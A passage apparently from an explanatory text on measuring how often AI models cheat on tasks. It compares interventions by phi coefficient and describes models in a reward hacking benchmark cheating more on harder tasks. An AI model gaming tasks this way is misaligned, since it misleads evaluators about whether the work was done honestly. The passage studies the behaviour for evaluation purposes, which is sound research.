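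phi = ½ × .057 / √(.0365 × .9635) = .0285 / .1875 = .15.

In one experiment, Kouremetis's strictest instruction prevented about three quarters of the cheating and has a phi of .30. In another, Thaman's changes prevented seven eighths of the cheating, but their phi is about .15, close to the maximum possible in that experiment, .19. Ranking the two interventions by phi would put Kouremetis's first, even though it prevented a smaller share of the cheating.

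A model that rarely cheats on one set of tasks may cheat more on another. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. An evaluator who used only the standard tasks could find almost no difference between such models, and would not know whether they differ when an honest solution is harder to find.
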